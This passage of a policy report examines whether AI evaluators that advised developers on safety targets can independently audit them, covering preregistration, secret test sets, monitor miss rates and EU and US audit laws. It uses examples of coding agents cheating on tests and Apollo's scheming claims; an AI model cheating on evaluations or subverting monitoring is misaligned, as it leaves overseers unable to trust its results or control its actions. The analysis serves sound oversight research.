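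METR built these measures to stop secrets from leaking, not to protect auditors' judgement from bias. To reduce self-review, a firewall has to keep the people who gave the advice from conducting, supervising or editing the audit. It doesn't need to hide the advice, and often couldn't. For example, everyone on METR's embedded team can read what ARC Evals published about scaling policies in 2023.

A strict wall in both directions between an evaluator's collaborators and its audit team would also keep useful information from the auditors. METR disclosed that some of the non-public evidence behind its updated review of Anthropic's automated-research argument came from other collaborations with Anthropic. Reviewers behind a complete wall might never have seen that evidence, or known to ask for it. An evaluator therefore has to choose between better-informed reviewers and more independent ones.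 It would make sense for the collaborators to share data and test logs, but to withhold their opinion of whether the target was adequate until the audit team had reached its own.

A firewall between the staff who helped set an AI system's targets and those who audit it is weak protection at best in a small organisation, because both teams share the organisation's reputation. It probably helps most when the advice came from a few identifiable people and attracted little notice.

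The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover evaluators in talks about a job and former employees who helped to assess their old company, the two employment cases that AEF-1's checklist misses. The length of the period determines whom it excludes, and a long one would remove evaluators from a field that is short of them.

### Registering the methods early

Medical researchers often publish their methods before collecting data, so that they can't pick the analysis that gives the answer they want. Evaluators could likewise publish the rule for passing before testing a system.

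Suppose a coding agent passes an evaluation if it cheats in under 5% of 200 runs. Suppose also that it plainly cheats in 5% of its work and does something borderline, such as copying an expected answer and admitting it, in another 2%. The agent would pass about 10% of the time if the borderline runs count as cheating and about 45% of the time if they don't. An evaluator that decides what to count after reading the transcripts could therefore change the agent's chance of passing without doing anything it thought was dishonest.

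An evaluator that advised on the target should register its definition of cheating, the number of runs and the pass rule when it recommends the 5% target, and the developer should publish them with the target. Registering them at the start of the audit is too late, because by then the evaluator may have seen months of the developer's trial results and have a fair idea which definition the agent would pass under. If the evaluator later wants to change any of these terms, it can explain why, and readers will see the change.

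Registration works better for counting failures than for searching for unexpected ones, which evaluators can't list beforehand. In its alignment assessment at OpenAI, for example, METR can revise its searches and experiments as it goes. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be able to choose their methods and widen the scope when problems emerge. An evaluator could register the pass rule for the headline figure and leave the rest of the investigation open, as long as it reports the two separately.

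Registering a target in advance prevents people from reinterpreting it later to suit the results, but it doesn't show whether a target such as 5% was strict enough.

### Keeping the tests secret

Secret tests stop a developer from training its system to pass them, which is why SecureBio keeps its tasks private and why Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. Secrecy is harder to keep when the evaluator helped design the target, because a good adviser shows the developer what it means by cheating, and the easiest way to do that is with examples.

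Suppose the evaluator shared 100 of its 200 tasks while advising on the 5% cheating target and kept the other 100 back. The developer's engineers used the shared tasks to improve the agent. In the audit, the agent cheats on 1 shared task and 8 unseen ones, so it passes with an overall rate of 4.5%. On the unseen tasks alone, its rate is 8% and it would have failed. If the agent were equally likely to cheat on either set, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about one time in thirty.

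An evaluator that has given advice should report the two groups separately or write new tasks for the audit. New tasks are expensive, and the same people tend to write similar tasks, which a developer that has seen 100 examples can partly anticipate. Having a second evaluator write them would be safer still.

Embedded evaluators' tests can also leak, because they usually run on the developer's models and computers, where the developer can record every prompt. The evaluators' contracts would have to forbid the developer from using those records for training, and someone would have to check that it complied.

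An evaluator that keeps its live tasks secret can publish its definitions, its pass rule and a few retired tasks, and let another evaluator inspect the live ones in confidence. Outsiders then have a second evaluator's opinion of the test, but they still can't check the live tasks themselves.

### A second evaluator for the question of adequacy

Apollo Research's work with OpenAI is the closest public case of an evaluator judging criteria that it framed. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposed building embedded evaluations around developers' safety claims, which the evaluator would try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. A day later, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. In November, OpenAI engaged Apollo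 to assess four nearly identical claims.

Using claims is a good idea because a claim can turn out to be false, unlike an invitation to "review safety". Apollo published its list before the engagement, so anyone can compare it with the claims in the engagement, and some of the wording changed. Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the claim in the engagement is that it "would be detectable". A developer could satisfy the later version by showing that a careful reader could spot such reasoning, even if its own monitoring would miss it. Apollo also wrote that strong tests should suggest that a model has no propensity for subversion. The later claim is that strong tests don't elicit it, which is easier to establish and proves less. It isn't public who changed the wording or why.

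Apollo can judge whether the four claims are true, but that doesn't settle whether they are the right claims to test. Apollo deliberately defined scheming narrowly, as a model's attempts to subvert its own or its successors' alignment and control. A model that hid mistakes from customers but left its developer's controls alone could therefore satisfy all four claims. That may be a good scope for one evaluation, but people who hear that OpenAI's models "passed" may think it covers more. Apollo's access also extends only to the agreed claims. If it came to think that a fifth claim mattered, it might not be able to get the data to test it, though it plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

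A second evaluator could review the scope without repeating Apollo's tests. It would only need to read the four claims, ask what could go badly wrong even if all of them held, and publish the answer. This would take much less work than a full second audit and could probably be done with less access.

When the target is a number, a second evaluator should work out its own answer before it sees the first evaluator's reasons. For example, if a monitor is allowed to miss one attack in a hundred and the developer's agents attempt 20 harmful actions a week, a monitor at that limit will miss about 10 a year. If one in twenty of those could do serious damage, the developer should expect about one serious miss every two years. The second evaluator can calculate this without knowing why the first chose the limit, then show the figure to the people who would bear the damage so they can decide whether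 to accept it.

The same calculation shows when a target goes out of date. If the developer runs ten times as many agents and they misbehave at the same rate, the monitor will miss about 100 actions a year, about five of them serious, while still meeting its target. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. This monitor's certificate could lapse when attempts exceed, say, 40 a week.

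When two American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let a panel member with a relevant tie to industry join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Bak-Coleman recommends this practice as a model for AI evaluators. An evaluator that proposed a target could similarly explain its reasoning and answer questions, but leave the conclusion to someone else.

A second evaluator without the first one's blind spots is hard to find. Somebody from another safety field, such as aviation or chemical engineering, would know less about AI agents but be less likely to share the first evaluator's assumptions. That may be a good trade for judging adequacy, which is mostly about consequences.

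### Criteria from an outside body

If a standards body or regulator set the threshold, an evaluator could advise a developer on meeting it without having written it. The threshold could still be badly designed. A uniform 1% limit on missed harmful actions would allow about 10 misses a year at a developer whose agents attempt 20 harmful actions a week, and about 1,000 at one whose agents attempt 2,000. A limit on the expected number of serious misses would treat the two more evenly, though developers would argue about how to count those misses.

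A standards body currently has little to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and Anthropic was talking only about access and reporting, which are easier to agree on than how much risk to tolerate. A standards committee would also recruit its experts from the evaluators and developers. An evaluator whose staff drafted a clause in a shared standard would still have a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than if they had drafted it for a client, because more people would have debated the clause first. Committees are also slow, and a threshold that took two years to agree on might apply to agents that are no longer used.

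### Accreditation

Someone has to enforce these rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several levels of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

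Unlike a voluntary standard, an accrediting body could keep a confidential register where evaluators bound by secrecy could disclose the advice they had given. It could also re-examine a sample of finished audits to check whether evaluators were easier on targets they had helped to set, which would provide evidence the field lacks. And it could bar a developer from using an adviser as its auditor on the same subject.

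It would also be expensive, especially for small evaluators. A firm like Accenture can afford a compliance department, while a nonprofit with thirty staff might have to take several of them off testing models to fill in forms. That could leave the market to the large consultancies, which have the most other business with developers. A body set up too early might also accredit people for following methods that don't work. On Brundage and colleagues' own scale of assurance levels, which runs from 1 to 4 and rises as the auditor relies less on the company's word, the best current practice reaches only level 1. The scale also doesn't cover an auditor's reliance on its own past advice, so an auditor could verify everything the company told it and still take its own old recommendation on trust.

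The Great American AI Act, a US bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would go further than accreditation. It would have a government centre license "independent verification organisations" and require frontier developers to hire one for regular audits. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these organisations would judge whether a developer had followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate, and say what it should do differently. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version she planned to introduce would require developers to do what the organisation thought necessary, which would give evaluators a power they now lack. But an organisation that ordered a developer to halve its monitor's miss rate in one audit would have to judge in the next whether that had been enough. The licensing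 body could avoid this by giving the next audit to a different organisation, provided it had licensed at least two that were competent in each speciality.

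## What do AI laws and official codes require of an evaluator who gave advice?

The main AI laws do not appear to mention advice on a system's targets. Several cover it indirectly by restricting consultancy or reviews of one's own work, but the strictest of these laws apply to areas such as face recognition, hiring software and social media. For companies that build the most capable models, the rules on auditor independence are mostly about money, such as a ban on paying the auditor according to the result.

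### European Union

The EU's AI Act lets developers check for themselves whether many high-risk systems meet its requirements. Others, such as AI inside medical devices that already need outside inspection, need approval from a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has approved to do these checks. Article 31, which says who can be a notified body, has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*.

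The European Commission's *Article 31* bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from being "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems". It also bars them from any activity that "might conflict with their independence of judgement", particularly consultancy. The ban covers the organisation as well as individual assessors, so separating its advisers from its auditors probably wouldn't be enough.

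If a notified body suggests that a face recognition system should wrongly match no more than one stranger in a thousand, and the developer designs the system around that figure, the body has arguably taken part in the design. Even if it hasn't, the suggestion looks like consultancy. Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets no waiting period, so it is unclear how long an assessor who once gave such advice would stay barred.

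Article 31 doesn't cover evaluators of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Act sets separate obligations for those models, and developers can show that they meet them by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

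Signatories to the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code covers evaluators' competence and their dependence on the developer, but doesn't appear to restrict those who have given advice.

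Adding a restriction on evaluators who gave the developer advice could backfire, because a developer that had already consulted every competent evaluator could truthfully report that it had found no eligible one and rely on its own tests.

The Digital Services Act has the clearest rule on timing. The rule covers audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including several owned by Google and Meta. They must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their obligations, which include assessing and reducing the risks their services pose to society.

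Under article 37, an organisation can't audit a platform if it sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It must also commit to providing none for 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result.

For example, if a firm finishes advising a platform on a limit for harmful recommendations in March 2026, it can't start an audit that covers the subject until March 2027. If the audit ends in June 2027, the firm can't advise on the subject again until June 2028. A platform that rehires its auditor every year can therefore never take separate advice from that auditor on the same subject.

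The article still requires auditors to give advice as part of the audit when their opinion is not fully positive. They must recommend specific measures and a timetable, and the following year they may have to judge whether those measures worked. Once the 12 months are over, the firm can also audit the platform against a limit the firm itself proposed.

### State and city laws in the United States

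In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a broad law on frontier AI safety, after California and New York. All three laws use the same basic template, but Illinois added compulsory audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

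The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that make very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which includes following the developer's own framework.

Under the Act, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and can't make payment depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or "independent", and its audit provision doesn't mention earlier advice. But the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". An accounting firm would take this to include its profession's rules on auditors reviewing their own work. A nonprofit that tests models has no equally settled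 rules, so the same advice might disqualify the accounting firm but not the nonprofit.

Auditors must disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit" and their procedures for managing conflicts. If someone at the auditing organisation who didn't work on the audit gave the advice, the wording doesn't clearly require the audit report to mention it. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

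When an auditor finds a material breach, its report must include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance. The audit provision does not require a different auditor the next year, so an auditor could recommend a new procedure in 2028 and assess it in 2029. This is normal in auditing, and most recommendations should be about procedures because the audit is about compliance.

The Act also lets developers set their own thresholds. Each framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses them, but the Act doesn't specify how strict they should be, so a developer could fully comply with lax ones.

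California has the US rule that comes closest to banning self-review. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes in detail. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state must register with a state agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under these laws, an auditor:

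- can't evaluate its own prior work
- can't do an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

As Mondaq describes it, the ban on evaluating one's own work has no time limit. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which the state recognises as having particular expertise. SB 813 takes effect in January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and Mondaq reports that an executive order has brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the idea of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. An organisation that spent a year there answering engineers' questions would do a lot of work that it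 couldn't later evaluate.

Neither law makes a developer commission an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Developers may want one anyway, since it can reduce their legal liability. A separate law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those would probably be covered audits. If so, a consultant that advised an operator on an acceptable rate of missed signs of self-harm might not be able to audit the chatbot against that rate.

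New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the precautions against them. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and not an audit mandate. Neither requirement stops a developer from using its own adviser as the evaluator, as long as it describes the arrangement truthfully.

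New York City's Local Law 144 has required third-party audits since 2023, although DLA Piper calls the Illinois Act the only US AI law with such a requirement. The New York law prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if it is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also can't have a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor during the audit.

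The law is strict about past involvement, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a tool is fair enough. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group and compares the rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor can't have recommended one.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

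The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would separate the jobs of checking compliance and judging adequacy. It grew out of the discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Its restrictions on this auditor are almost the same as those in Illinois, and none of them covers earlier advice.

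Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would assess whether the framework and precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This is the only one of the US texts that would clearly require an outsider to judge whether a developer's target is right.

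The bill builds self-review into this assessment. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend any needed fixes. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The bill doesn't itself require developers to make the fixes, though regulations could.

Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier would also have seven days to report that an earlier recommendation was no longer adequate. But the verifier would decide when that had happened, and if the recommendation had been bad from the start, it could lose its licence by saying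 so. The threat of revocation could therefore make a verifier more careful when it gives advice but more defensive afterwards.

As a partial remedy, the bill would let the official in charge order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and nothing in the text would prevent a different verifier from doing it.

Each verifier would have to certify that it had no conflicts of interest, but the bill leaves the definition of a conflict to regulations. Those regulations would cover funding, revenue, staff and leadership, to ensure independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". They could include a rule about a verifier's earlier advice, but wouldn't have to.

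President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called it "morally binding", though it has no legal weight. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor would assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so a control built around a lax target could pass.

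The published text doesn't define "independent." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the text doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply. Presumably, OpenAI could name Apollo Research as its auditor, and Anthropic could name METR.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards are. A company that is short of time in January might well ask its new auditor to help write them, and nothing in the accord discourages this. Setting the standards first would have delayed the hiring by a few weeks, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their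 work.

### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What disqualifies an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 31 | In force since August 2025 | Bodies that assess high-risk systems | Involvement in design; consultancy that might affect its judgement |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories with the riskiest general-purpose models | Dependence on the developer; no apparent rule on advice |
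| Digital Services Act, article 37 | In force | Very large platforms and search engines | Related non-audit services within 12 months before the audit; fees that depend on the result |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers | Financial interest either way; pay that depends on the result |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Signed; registration due by 2029 | Auditors, if a company hires one | Evaluating its own prior work; interests that would impair objectivity |
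| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nothing, as there is no audit |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force; enforced since 2023 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Any past part in developing, using or distributing the tool |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in committee | Large frontier developers | Same as Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill in committee | Very large frontier developers | Conflicts that regulations would define |
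| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Six signatories | Not defined |

### Applying the rules to the 5% cheating target

The evaluator in the coding-agent example proposed the 5% target, wrote the test, and audited the agent a few months later. Some of these laws wouldn't cover a coding agent, but their tests of independence still give different answers about whether that evaluator is independent.

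Under the Digital Services Act's test, the evaluator couldn't do the audit until a year after it had advised on the subject. Article 31 of the EU AI Act would almost certainly rule it out too, and sets no period after which it would become eligible again.

New York City's test depends on what counts as developing the agent. Suggesting a limit probably doesn't count. But if the developer retrained the agent on some of the evaluator's tasks until it cheated less, the evaluator arguably helped to develop it.

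The outcome under California's law is the hardest to predict. Its ban on evaluating one's own prior work makes more sense if "work" means something the auditor contributed to the company's own controls. It can't sensibly cover every test an auditor has written, because auditors would then need new tests for every job. On the narrower reading, the evaluator could use its test but couldn't report on whether a 5% limit was a suitable control. It is less clear whether it could report that the agent had met the limit. One could argue that such a report evaluates only the agent, or that the limit is part of the control, so the agent and the control can't be evaluated separately.

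Whether California's ban applied would also depend on where the developer had written the target. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if the 5% limit was in the framework, checking it would probably be a covered audit. If the limit was only in a contract with a customer, state law wouldn't require the developer to meet it, and the same evaluator could probably certify the same agent.

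In Illinois the evaluator could probably do the audit if it had no financial interest in the developer. An unpaid invoice for the advice might count as one, but the Act doesn't settle this. The audit would cover the 5% limit only if the developer had put it in its framework as a precaution against catastrophic risk. The evaluator would then have to report whether the developer had kept to the limit, but not whether 5% was low enough. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would work the same way.

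The bill's verification assessment would address that question directly, so an evaluator that had recommended the 5% would have to judge its own recommendation. Whether it could do the assessment would depend on regulations that can be written only if the bill passes. The Code of Practice and the accord would apparently allow the evaluator to proceed, and the RAISE Act does not provide for an audit.

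The texts also omit several ordinary situations. Article 37 refers to services, which would probably include free advice to one platform but not a public blog post that the platform copied. None of the US laws and bills clearly covers an evaluator whose advice the developer rejected, or one that objected that 5% was too lax but still helped write the clause. The second evaluator has the better claim to be impartial about the target, but a literal ban on reviewing one's own work would be more likely to disqualify it.

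A developer may have to satisfy several of these rules at once. Since the state laws share a template, a company will probably publish one framework for all of them, and one audit would be cheaper than several. If that audit covered compliance with California law, California's ban on self-review would apply. A developer could avoid the ban and keep its adviser as auditor by commissioning an audit for Illinois alone.
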